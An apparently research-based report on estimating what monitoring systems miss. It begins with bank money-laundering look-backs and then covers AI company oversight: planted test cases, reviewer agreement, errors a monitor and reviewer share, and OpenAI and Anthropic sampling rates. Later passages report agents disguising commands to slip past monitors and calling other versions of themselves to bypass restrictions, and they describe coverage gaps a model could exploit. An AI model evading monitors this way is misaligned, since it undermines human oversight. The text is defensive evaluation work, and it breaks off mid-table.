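The intervals use Wilson's method, described earlier, and assume the consultant chose accounts at random, which neither document confirms. "Productive or potentially productive" means the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity. Not every such account would have led to a report, so the 38% does not show an improvement since the bank's own tests found 50%.

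The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports if the Security Blanket cap had stayed at 1,000 alerts a month from April 2006 to December 2008 instead of falling to 500. If the lower cap applied throughout those 33 months, it removed 16,500 alerts, of which about 3.4% would have led to a report. That is much lower than 22%, which suggests that the definition matters a lot, although the two figures may also come from different years.

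In October 2015, the bank agreed to a consent order with the OCC that led to a look-back, a re-examination of past activity to find what monitoring had missed. Staff reanalysed 1.7 billion account transactions, along with smaller numbers of money transfers and cash vault transactions. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million. FinCEN divides the reports by cause:

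| Part of the look-back | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | 987 | over $220 million |
| Queries, in a later period | 541 | over $90 million |
| Money transfers | 431 | over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vaults | 162 | over $380 million |

The gap in monitoring high-risk customers and cash vaults accounts for the fewest missed reports but more than half the money. A bank that ranked its monitoring gaps only by the number of missed reports would have fixed this one last.

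About 9% of the look-back alerts led to a report. This isn't comparable with the 50% from the bank's own tests, because those covered only cases just under the caps on certain Queries. The look-back removed or raised limits across the monitor, so it also produced alerts from much further below the caps, where a smaller share normally leads to a report. It also covered later years, customers the bank had wrongly rated, and transfers the bank had never scored. In addition, one report can deal with several alerts.

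The 9% figure is also not the false omission rate, because the look-back applied a second monitor to old activity and investigators reviewed only what that monitor flagged. Patterns missed by both the old and new rules appear in none of these figures. Recall can't be calculated either, partly because neither document includes the number of reports the bank had filed on time.

Most parts of the look-back covered six months, while the caps lasted at least five years. If the 987 reports linked to the caps were typical of a six-month period, the five-year total would be nearly 10,000. This estimate is rough because the bank's size and its caps changed over the period.

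### Transfers with no score

The 431 reports on money transfers came from a gap in coverage. From May 2009 to July 2014, people without an account could send money through Western Union at the bank's branches, and SearchSpace did not process those transfers. A below-the-line test could not have found these transfers at any threshold, because they had no score and were not in the sampling frame.

Branch employees had noticed some of the suspicious transfers and sent in referral forms about them for years, but the bank's investigators did not look at any of the forms until June 2013. The consultant tested a sample of the older forms and concluded that the bank had failed to file about 77 reports between June 2009 and December 2011.

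Sampling could have worked if the bank had drawn from the branches' own transfer records. In 2012 the average transfer was about $530. At that average, the 650,000 transfers in the look-back were worth roughly $340 million, so the $12 million in late reports was about 3.5% of the total. If the suspicious transfers were about average in size, a random sample of 100 would very probably have included at least one. But a single $530 payment looks harmless, so the reviewer would also have needed to see the sender's other transfers.

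FinCEN set the bank's penalty at $185 million. The bank could satisfy it by paying $70 million to the Treasury if its parent company also paid what it owed under an agreement with prosecutors, including a $528 million forfeiture. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate.

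Deloitte found the cost of a missed case hard to determine because there is no scale of fines. The $185 million penalty comes to about $87,000 for each late report. That overstates the cost of one missed case, because the penalty also covered other violations and the look-back found only some of the missed cases. Even so, the savings from not reviewing alerts at a 50% yield look tiny by comparison.

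### Stale rules and missing records

TD Bank left most of its transactions unmonitored and neglected the rules it did have. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* describes the bank's monitoring program as "effectively static" from 2014 to 2022. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives the details, though TD Bank neither admits nor denies the parts of it that go beyond its guilty pleas.

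TD Bank launched Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone, for personal accounts in 2017. The bank later monitored it with rules designed for wire transfers. One rule could raise an alert only if an account received at least $10,000 within five business days, but Zelle's limits were $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days. TD Bank expected these rules to produce fewer than ten alerts a month. Its customers made about 300 million Zelle payments between 2017 and 2023, or more than three million a month.

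A below-the-line test would have done little to fix this. Lowering the threshold to $8,000 would have flagged a few more accounts, but staff were especially worried about large numbers of small payments. To catch those, the bank needed a rule that counted payments. Staff asked for one in October 2020, and the bank introduced it in February 2023.

The bank also restricted changes to its list of high-risk countries. Managers approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives", so staff could remove countries from the list but not add any. Under that policy, recalibration cannot raise recall and may lower it.

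Some rules were not running at all. In 2011 managers "paused" a rule on large cash deposits into business accounts, and it stayed off for at least ten years. The pause prevented more than 150 alerts for one group of customers alone. Testing each active threshold would not reveal a missing rule, so someone has to compare the rules that should be running with those that are.

TD Bank tuned its active rules, but in the earlier years mostly to reduce false positives. A 2015 validation found the methods "not statistically adequate". The bank adopted a new method, but by 2020 half of the mandatory rule reviews had been outstanding for three years.

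TD Bank learned the size of its coverage gap when it compared its old monitoring system with a planned replacement. One presentation showed that the new system would cover another $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%. Executives saw at least four such comparisons between August 2023 and February 2024, but they neither added controls nor told regulators. As at U.S. Bank, the evidence was available well before anyone acted on it. FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion.

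Metro Bank in Britain took almost three years to discover the main cause of a gap in its transaction monitoring. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces most of the gap to a mistake in how the bank's software read dates. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the account record did not reach the monitor. The monitor then rejected every transaction on that account until the record was updated. From June 2016 to July 2019, this kept more than 46.5 million transactions, worth over £31.5 billion, out of monitoring.

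The rejected records went into folders that nobody checked regularly. Junior staff raised them with senior staff and committees in 2017 and 2018, but the bank took no substantive action. It found the date error only in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to a different system. In December 2020 it began comparing the number of records sent to the monitor each day with the numbers the monitor accepted and rejected. This check requires no sampling or judgement about what is suspicious, and could have exposed the fault soon after the system went live.

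Metro's look-back also had a coding error that went unnoticed at first and left out many affected customers. An audit later added 4,946 alerts to the original 10,162. The bank filed 153 late reports, including 29 from the alerts that the first review had missed. It had already filed 1,403 reports on customers in the look-back, so the gap had not hidden those customers completely. The FCA fined the bank about £16.7 million.

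A rule can also fail after transactions have reached the monitor. Coinbase Europe, a cryptocurrency firm, had 21 rules for high-risk activity, five of which did not work fully between April 2021 and April 2022. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), the monitor failed to match some transactions with high-risk addresses the firm had on record. This affected 30.4 million transactions, about 31% of the total. The firm agreed to a penalty of about €21.5 million.

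Rescreening flagged 184,790 of those transactions, and the company filed 2,708 reports. If each report concerned one transaction, about one in 11,000 of the rescreened transactions was reportable. Reviewers would have needed a random sample of roughly 34,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Testing each rule with a payment to a listed address would have found the fault with far less work.

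The three look-backs had very different yields:

| Company | Additional cases flagged | Late reports | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank | 24,179 | 2,121 | 8.8% |
| Coinbase Europe | 184,790 | 2,708 | 1.5% |
| Metro Bank | 15,108 | 153 | 1.0% |

Part of the reason may be that the companies missed cases in different ways. U.S. Bank's caps removed accounts that its monitor had just ranked as suspicious. Metro missed accounts because of when customers first used them, which probably had much less to do with crime. Reporting standards also differ between countries, so the table is not a ranking of how well the companies monitored accounts.

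### Banks that do not appear in the files

Regulators publish files like these when something has gone badly wrong. They would have no reason to write one about a bank that tested below the line every year, found a yield of 2% and adjusted its thresholds. The files therefore cannot show how often such tests work, and the 30% to 80% yield at U.S. Bank cannot be used to estimate the yield at an ordinary bank.

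Published cases also leave out failures that nobody has discovered. Metro found its date error by accident, and the fault could have lasted longer without the upgrade. Other banks may have similar faults today, but counting published cases gives no estimate of how many.

Within a case, the agencies choose the figures that support it, and if the case settles, no court tests those figures. The two U.S. Bank documents differ on small points, such as whether the bank had 30 or 32 investigators in 2012. More importantly, they often omit denominators, such as the number of cases in the below-threshold tests.

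A late report also doesn't prove a crime. The Central Bank of Ireland says it cannot tell whether any of the transactions that Coinbase Europe reported led to a criminal offence. Like the banks' own below-the-line tests, the look-backs therefore measure what investigators found suspicious.

### Do launderers know the thresholds?

Data from a bank that was not facing a penalty avoids some of these problems. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) used payments at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, to test whether its secret alert thresholds had leaked. If launderers knew a threshold, they could use structuring, also called smurfing, to stay just under it. There would then be more payments than expected below the threshold and fewer than expected above it.

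To measure the excess, Jensen and colleagues needed a counterfactual distribution, meaning the pattern of payments that would exist if nobody were avoiding the threshold. They first converted each amount *t* to a logarithmic scale centred on the threshold *T*:

*z* = ln(*t*) − ln(*T*)

They sorted the payments into bins and fitted a smooth curve, a high-degree polynomial, to the bins away from the threshold. The curve then predicted what the bins near the threshold should contain. If *n* is the actual share of payments in a bin and *n̂* is the predicted share, the estimate of smurfing is

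*ζ* = Σ (*n* − *n̂*) just below the threshold + Σ (*n̂* − *n*) just above it

Suppose the curve predicts 10% of payments in the bin below and 9% in the bin above, but the actual figures are 10.8% and 8.6%. Then *ζ* is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 percentage points. To allow for chance, Jensen and colleagues redrew the payments 10,000 times and recalculated *ζ* each time. They counted a result as evidence of smurfing only if at least 95% of the recalculated values were above zero.

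The first test of the method used simulated payments. When 0.5% of the payments were split into smaller ones, the method detected the change under every setting, in data sets of 50,000 and 250,000 payments. When only 0.1% were split, it missed the change in the smaller set and detected it under two of three settings in the larger one.

In Spar Nord's real payments from 2019, none of the five estimates at the true thresholds showed smurfing. The closest estimate was 0.12 percentage points, with a lower limit of −0.01. The other two estimates for the same type of payment were negative.

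For the smaller data set, this null result is weaker evidence than the simulations suggest. The estimates were −1.0 and −3.2 points, compared with −0.1 and −0.5 for simulated payments with no smurfing. The curve seems to fit the real payments less well. In the simulations, splitting 0.5% of payments raised *ζ* by only about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If a poor fit lowers the estimate by three points, *ζ* would still be negative even with smurfing on that scale.

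After Spar Nord abolished the threshold for this type of payment, Jensen and colleagues ran a second test. They compared payments in the last month before the change with those in the same period a year later, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They found no significant difference (*p* = 0.26). But at the 2019 volume of about 4,000 payments a month, only a gap of roughly three percentage points or more would have been significant. The test also works only if launderers who knew the old threshold learned that it had been abolished.

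The main method assumes that launderers do not split the very largest payments and that they prefer amounts just under the threshold. Jensen and colleagues tested neither assumption. A launderer who makes many payments far below the threshold would leave no cluster to find. The study also covers only two types of payment at one bank.

Its method could still usefully supplement below-the-line tests, because it needs no human reviews and a bank can repeat it every month. The invented bank suspected that customers had learned its new cash threshold, because its second test found more reportable cases just below it. The suspicion would be stronger if deposits had also begun to cluster there. Otherwise, the bank should look for another explanation, such as stricter investigators or chance. Customers did not need to know about U.S. Bank's caps for yields just below them to be high, because the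 bank had stopped reviewing accounts when it ran out of investigators.

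## Tests in which the right answer is known

In both the look-backs and the Spar Nord study, nobody knows for certain which customers were laundering money. Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing the bad cases themselves. They can then check whether a sample, or a monitor and its reviewers, gives the right answer. How much they learn depends on how closely the invented cases resemble real ones.

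### A million labelled payments

Nitarach and colleagues tested weighted sampling on AMLworld, a collection of simulated payments, each labeled. One test set has 1,015,669 payments, of which 1,251 (0.12%) are illicit, and the other has 1,384,810, of which 756 (0.05%) are illicit. The researchers wanted to try language models on this data, but a separate prompt for every payment would have cost too much, so they looked for small subsets that would give the same answer as the full sets.

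The method keeps all the illicit payments and adds twice as many harmless ones. It first takes the harmless payments that other models rate as suspicious, because these are the most likely to be false alarms. It draws the rest at random from three groups, sorted by how hard the payments are to classify. In the first dataset, each randomly drawn payment is weighted to represent about 470 payments, and the whole subset contains 3,753 payments, or one in 271. Without weighting, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 33% on the subset, compared with only 0.12% on the full data. Weighting brings the subset figure back to 0.12%.

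To check the method, Nitarach and colleagues used one kind of model to choose the subset and another to make the predictions, then swapped them. They drew 500 subsets for each configuration and compared the estimates of F1 with the exact value from the full data. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Illicit rate | Model tested | Typical error, uniform draws | Typical error, suspicious ones kept | Interval width, uniform draws | Interval width, suspicious ones kept |
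|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | XGBoost | 6.8 | 0.0 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.12% | LightGBM | 7.4 | 1.6 | 40 | 53 |
| 0.05% | XGBoost | 4.4 | 0.6 | 27 | 28 |
| 0.05% | LightGBM | 6.0 | 2.6 | 27 | 27 |

The improvement came from keeping the suspicious-looking harmless payments. Sorting by difficulty without keeping them did no better than uniform draws.

The intervals were much too wide, containing the true value 99.6% to 100% of the time when the target was at least 95%. In the first set, they were also wider for the more accurate method, because it samples from several groups and each group needs its own stricter limit. Drawing four times as many harmless payments narrowed the widest interval from 55 points to 33. An operator who draws one sample can't see that the estimate is nearly right and has only the wide interval to judge it by.

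A bigger problem for an operator is that every method in the table keeps every illicit payment, which is possible only because the payments are already labelled. An operator samples to find the bad cases. Nitarach and colleagues also knew the misses exactly and had to estimate the false alarms, which is the reverse of the operator's problem.

A second comparison, with 50 draws per method, included samplers without this advantage. Simple random subsets of the same size contained between one and five illicit payments, and their F1 estimates were off by an average of 18 points in the first set and 35 in the second. A sampler that divided its draws by the models' scores, which is closer to what an operator could do, caught about 49 of the 1,251 illicit payments in the first set. Its F1 estimates were off by 6 points in the first set and 11 in the second. Stratifying by score therefore helps even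 when the sampler misses most of the bad cases, although these scores came from the same models whose accuracy was being estimated.

A test with known labels can still have other faults. In one such test, seven language models flagged so many harmless payments that their precision was about what they would have got by flagging every payment. But the prompts didn't specify which payment to judge, and in 324 of the 3,753 cases that payment was missing from the text. Nitarach and colleagues report both faults and don't attribute the result to the models' reasoning alone.

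### Planted cases

AI companies can also test the monitor directly by running constructed transcripts of bad behaviour through it. GovAI calls these synthetic attacks, and as far as it knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about using them to test offline monitoring.

The main advantage of planted cases is that they require far fewer reviews than random sampling. If a monitor flags all 29 planted cases, its recall on cases of that kind is at least 90% with 95% confidence, because a monitor with lower recall would flag all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). The AI company in the earlier example needed about 67,000 clean random reviews to show the same recall. Planted cases can also test whether a monitor catches harms that have never happened, which no sample of real activity can contain.

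Tests with known answers are also good at revealing monitors that are not running. A single planted exchange sent through a contractor's account would have revealed on the first day that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were not running on contractor traffic. Sending it straight to the classifier would have shown nothing wrong, because the classifier itself worked. Random sampling would have been a poor way to find this fault. Anthropic's later scan found no concerning misuse in the stored transcripts, so a reviewer would have had to notice that the classifier records were missing.

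A monitor's flag rate is only part of the answer, however. For a person to catch a planted case, it has to get through every stage:

share caught = coverage × flag rate × share that passes the filters × share that reviewers recognise

Each factor is a share of the cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose the monitor sees 95% of activity and flags 90% of the bad cases it sees, the filters pass half of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the bad cases that reach them. Reviewers then catch about 34% of all bad cases, although the company could truthfully report a flag rate of 90%.

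The filters may matter more than any other stage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, puts Anthropic's flags at roughly 100,000 a week, of which people review about 50. If the filters chose at random, each flagged case would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. They presumably do far better than chance, but the flag rate Anthropic publishes isn't enough to tell how much better.

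There is even less evidence about how reliable the human reviewers are. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of them at either company, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for them as future work. GovAI wants companies to report what fraction of planted transcripts reach human review, and what fraction of those the reviewers escalate. It also asks for the share of activity monitored in each type of deployment and the delay before detection. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside assessors could examine which flags the system escalates and how reviewers handled past flags.

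Pistillo and colleagues prefer a single figure. A company would place flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all its agents' activity and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. Other industries already run similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the regulator knows. A single figure gives a company less room to report only the stage that looks best, but it doesn't show which stage to repair, so GovAI's separate figures are still useful. Either way, the result is probably too high, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

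The test also needs harmless cases, since a monitor that flags everything will catch every planted problem. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a trial of AI agents on 120 bundles of synthetic financial audit documents, in which 100 injected errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean baselines. Without the clean bundles for comparison, nobody could have known that the errors left no visible trace in the results.

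### When planted cases differ from real ones

GovAI's last recommendation is to make planted cases resemble real attacks, because the other figures mean little if they don't. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blunt misbehaviour and 40% of subtle misbehaviour. If nine in ten planted cases are blunt but nine in ten real cases are subtle, the measured recall will be about 90% when the true recall is about 46%. Planting more cases in the same proportions would reduce the random error in the estimate but wouldn't bring it closer to the true recall.

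Real incidents avoid this problem, but there are few of them. When Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for unintended internet access, the scan found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about. Four out of four is consistent with a recall as low as 47%, and the scan's designers knew what at least some of those incidents looked like.

A company also can't use planted cases to measure how often real misbehaviour happens. To measure that, and to find problems nobody thought to plant, it needs a random sample of unflagged sessions. The two methods can also check each other. Suppose the monitor that caught 400 bad sessions in a month flags 80% of planted cases. If real cases were equally easy to catch, there would be about 500 bad sessions, of which the monitor missed 100. A random sample of 3,000 from the other 998,000 sessions should then contain 0.3 bad ones on average, and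 fewer than one in 200 such samples would contain three or more. If reviewers do find three, the most likely explanation is that the planted cases are easier to catch than real ones, though mistaken reviewers could produce the same result.

A clean sample would settle much less, since the monitor could still have missed nearly 1,000 sessions.

### How far people and AI judges agree

Both methods depend on reviewers who can recognise misbehaviour when they see it. Researchers usually test this by giving the same transcripts to several people and measuring how often they agree. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for luck:

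κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Agreement between judges can be measured by κ = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*), where *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three people judged whether AI agents had completed 100 tasks, and the majority passed 44% of them. Two people who each passed 44% at random would agree about 51% of the time. The observed agreement was 89%, which gives a κ of 0.78.

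People agree about this well on other narrow questions. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), two annotators judged whether an agent had broken one stated rule or believed one planted falsehood in 120 single turns, and their agreement was 0.74. They did not see the earlier turns, so that they could concentrate on that question. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), annotators looked for signs of deception by impostor characters, and their agreement was 0.79 with each other and 0.71 with an AI judge.

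Long transcripts are harder. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for every fabricated value in long chains of deduction, and their agreement fell to 0.40. An AI judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict at 0.71. A majority vote averages out the differences between individuals, so it is easier to agree with than any one expert, and the higher figure doesn't mean that the AI was better than the experts.

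AI judges have trouble with length too. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 200 cases from coding agents, and three AI models judged the same cases. The models agreed strongly with people on whether an agent had read files it should not have, damaged its environment or exhausted its resources. They struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) used more detailed labels, which described what the agent was doing at each step. Agreement (κ) between one person and one AI model ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 on four of the categories, but the comparison covered only 56 steps from eight transcripts, so the exact values mean little.

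These scores don't carry over to a sample of unflagged sessions, because κ depends on how common bad cases are. Two reviewers would agree 89% of the time if each made independent errors on about 5.7% of cases. With roughly half the cases bad, their κ would be 0.78. If only one session in 1,000 were bad, they would still agree 89% of the time, but nearly all the sessions that either reviewer judged bad would be good, and κ would fall to about 0.01.

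In a sample of 3,000, that would mean about 170 false finds each. The number would probably be lower in practice, since ordinary sessions are easier to clear than the difficult tasks in a benchmark, but how much lower is unknown.

Errors that cancel out in a benchmark may not cancel out in a live sample. The AI judge in *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that use phone apps, disagreed with people on 148 criteria. It was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so its overall pass rate was about right. If almost every session in a live sample is good, few can be judged too leniently, and nearly all the errors will be good sessions wrongly flagged as bad.

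Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, sometimes make AI reviewers overzealous on purpose and have people check what they flag, using message numbers to find the relevant part of the transcript. The evaluators keep the human labels so they can test later versions of the reviewer against them. They also run several models on the same transcripts and use disagreements to find unclear rules.

More thorough human review is possible but expensive. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day visit to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in but stayed for six days. The two organizations examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and the AI assistance alone cost about $400,000. No company is likely to pay for such thorough review of tens of thousands of randomly chosen sessions.

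### Mistakes that a monitor and a reviewer share

Comparing models' verdicts can't reveal a case that all of them get wrong. This matters especially for random samples, because the monitor has already cleared every session in them. An AI reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the monitor will do worst on the bad sessions the sample is meant to find.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two judges fail together. If they miss bad cases at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of bad cases that both miss is

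*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose there are 1,000 bad sessions, and the monitor and the AI reviewer would each miss 20% of them. The monitor therefore lets 200 through. How many of those the reviewer catches depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | Missed by both | Share of the monitor's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.26 | 82 | 59% |
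| 0.36 | 98 | 51% |
| 1 | 200 | 0% |

The two middle values come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 models on fixed factual claims. When the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. In the worst case, which used the models' written answers, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

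The earlier correction for missed cases divides the upper limit by the reviewer's sensitivity. A company that measured sensitivity on a general set of bad sessions would use 80%, but the correct figure for unflagged sessions in the second row is 59%. Using 59% lowers the recall the company can guarantee after 3,000 clean reviews from 24% to 19%.

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a reviewer from another developer reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, shared more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges comparing answers, and found judges from different providers about as correlated as those from the same one. Gorbett and colleagues found a real drop in correlation across families but almost no drop in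 shared errors. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families, and another way of reading the activations reversed the order.

Accuracy made a much bigger difference, with shared errors ranging from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs. In the example above, replacing the reviewer with one from a different family cuts joint misses from 98 to 82, while halving the reviewer's miss rate to 10% within the same family cuts them to 63. So a company should generally choose the most accurate reviewer it can get and treat a different developer as a smaller bonus.

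However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve, so better models may be less independent of each other. Using a different kind of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models used as graders repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised decision model. Some of those may not have been errors, since the human graders also disagreed with each other. None of these results comes from a monitor and a reviewer reading agent transcripts, so the correlation between their errors could be higher or lower.

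Gorbett and colleagues detect some of the errors that two models share without using labels. They ask each model to judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors, which can be far below the true number. A model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes the check, and models trained to be consistent tend to make this kind of error.

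A company can learn more from planted cases that its monitor has missed. It would mix them unmarked with ordinary unflagged sessions and count how many the reviewer catches. Human reviewers should get the same test, especially if they work from AI-written summaries. With 50 such cases, a measured sensitivity of 59% has a margin of error of about 14 points. If the monitor misses one planted case in ten, the company will have to plant about 500 to collect 50 misses.

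## What AI companies disclose about monitoring their agents

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their agents' work an AI monitor reviews, but no company appears to have published the size and results of a random sample of unflagged activity. Outsiders can therefore judge roughly how much activity the monitors review, but not how much misbehaviour they miss.

### A thousand alerts in tens of millions of sessions

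In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. The monitor, a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives all of the agent's inputs, actions and written reasoning. OpenAI said the monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest comes from custom or local setups. More serious alerts go to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

Over five months, OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. Some agents disguised commands to get past monitors or called other versions of themselves to bypass restrictions. OpenAI detected no real sabotage or scheming.

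"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so there was at most one such alert for every 20,000 sessions. Even if every alert was genuine, 90% recall would allow only about 110 misses. By the rule of three, showing that misses were this rare would take about 540,000 reviews of sessions that raised no alert, all finding nothing wrong. After only 3,000 such reviews, the monitor could still have missed as many as 20,000 bad sessions, and recall could be as low as 5%.

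The lack of top-level alerts is also hard to interpret, because the monitor assigns the severity. If it rated a serious act as minor or missed it entirely, the count would still be zero. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure false negatives (bad sessions that its monitor passes) on real traffic.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI in July and August by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research. One of its main aims was to estimate what share of the agents' work OpenAI monitored. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For all agent traffic from the company's strongest models, the estimate was 75% to 94%.

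From May to July, the monitor skipped the steps in which an agent condenses its memory. These steps made up about 10% of eligible Codex traffic, so the monitor covered only about 89% of Codex traffic in that period. It also did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began.

OpenAI's March figure of 99.9% covered only coding traffic, so it does not contradict the wider estimate, but anyone who applied it to all agent work would have been badly misled. OpenAI was already changing the system during the exercise. It says it has patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the patches.

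### Agreement with employees

OpenAI's monitor flagged every session that employees had reported, but such agreement can overstate recall. For example, a deployment might have 1,000 bad sessions, of which 100 are blatant and 900 subtle. If the monitor flags all the blatant ones and a fifth of the subtle ones, it flags 280 in total, a recall of 28%. If employees report only 30 sessions, all of them blatant, the monitor will still have flagged every reported session.

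Ecologists use a similar comparison to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. If the first catch has *a* animals, the second has *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated population is

*N* = *ab* / *m*

With the figures above, the formula gives 280 × 30 / 30 = 280 bad sessions, so the monitor seems to have caught them all. But the formula works only if sessions caught by employees are no more likely than others to be caught by the monitor. Blatant misbehaviour is easier for both to detect, so the estimate is too low and the implied recall too high.

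The number of employee reports matters too. If there were only ten and the monitor caught them all, its recall could be only 74% even on blatant cases. The comparison can't show that a monitor is good, but it is still worth making because a monitor that missed half of what employees had noticed would clearly be a bad one.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic monitors different kinds of traffic at different rates. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) listed automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By the next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, two monitors were covering several kinds of internal traffic. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only the agent's output, while Claude Opus 4.8 also reads the prompt the agent was responding to.

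The rates below are from the summary by ai.rud.is. A scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent, and a tool call is a request to run a command or use another program. The last column shows how many bad items are needed for a 95% chance that the monitor reads at least one, assuming Anthropic picks items independently at random.

| Internal traffic | Monitor reads | Share sampled | Bad items needed |
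|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, common agent scaffolds | Output only | All | 1 |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 59 |
| Impactful tool calls, common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% | 11 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 15,000 |

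Roughly half the text from agent scaffolds reaches the fuller monitor at some point. But the monitoring doesn't cover all agent use, and there are simple ways to disable it.

At the low sampling rates, the monitor would probably notice a habit but miss a one-off act. This matters for Anthropic's safety case. One of the company's arguments, as thezvi paraphrases it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is that a model would have to think about a harmful scheme so often that a monitor would catch it at least once. The argument is strongest for common scaffolds, where a monitor reads all the extended reasoning. On traffic sampled at 0.2%, a model could think about its scheme hundreds of times with a good chance that no monitor would read any of it.

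The blogger also objects that, even at full coverage, signs of a dangerous scheme may look much like the milder misbehaviour that the company already detects and tolerates. If so, a reviewer would also have to recognise that the flagged case was different.

The August report covers events up to July 15, before Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal agent use. By August 31, the company had added a classifier to its test environments that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It did not give new sampling rates, so the table may already understate coverage.

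### Sampling before the monitor and after it

Anthropic's percentages describe how much traffic the monitor reads. They do not mean that people check some of the traffic it did not flag, although both are called "samples."

For every million items in the traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%, the monitor reads 2,000. If it flags ten of those, it passes 1,990. The other 998,000 are not unflagged cases in the sense bankers use, because the monitor never saw them. To find out what the monitor misses, people would have to read some of the 1,990 it passed.

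Sampling traffic before the monitor reads it can help estimate how much misbehaviour the full traffic contains. If the monitor reads one in every 500 items and flags ten, of which two turn out to be bad, the full traffic probably contains about 1,000 such items, with a 95% interval from about 120 to 3,600. But this counts only misbehaviour that the monitor can recognise. If the monitor misses 80% of bad items, the true number is five times the estimate, and reading more traffic with the same monitor will not correct it.

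A low sampling rate before the monitor also limits what people can learn afterwards. Even if they read all 1,990 items the monitor passed and found nothing wrong, by the rule of three the full million could still contain up to about 1,500 bad items. Drawing the human sample from the full million, then running the monitor on the same items, would be better. One set of reviews would then measure both how much bad activity never reaches the monitor and how much the monitor passes.

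Company statements can easily blur the difference between sampling as a form of monitoring and sampling to test the monitoring. Anthropic said in August that it had generally reviewed its evaluations only by running automated checks on "a sample of transcripts". Those checks were the monitoring itself, though a bank examiner might take them for a test of it.

### What 50 reviews a week could establish

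The roughly 50 transcripts that reach Anthropic's researchers each week are not a random sample either, because a monitor flagged them first.

If Anthropic instead used those 50 reviews to check random unflagged sessions, the results would build up slowly. The table applies that rate to the invented AI company, which runs a million sessions a month and confirms 400 bad ones. It assumes that reviewers would recognise any bad session they saw, but that none appears in the sample.

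| Time | Clean reviews | Upper limit on the false omission rate (95%) | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
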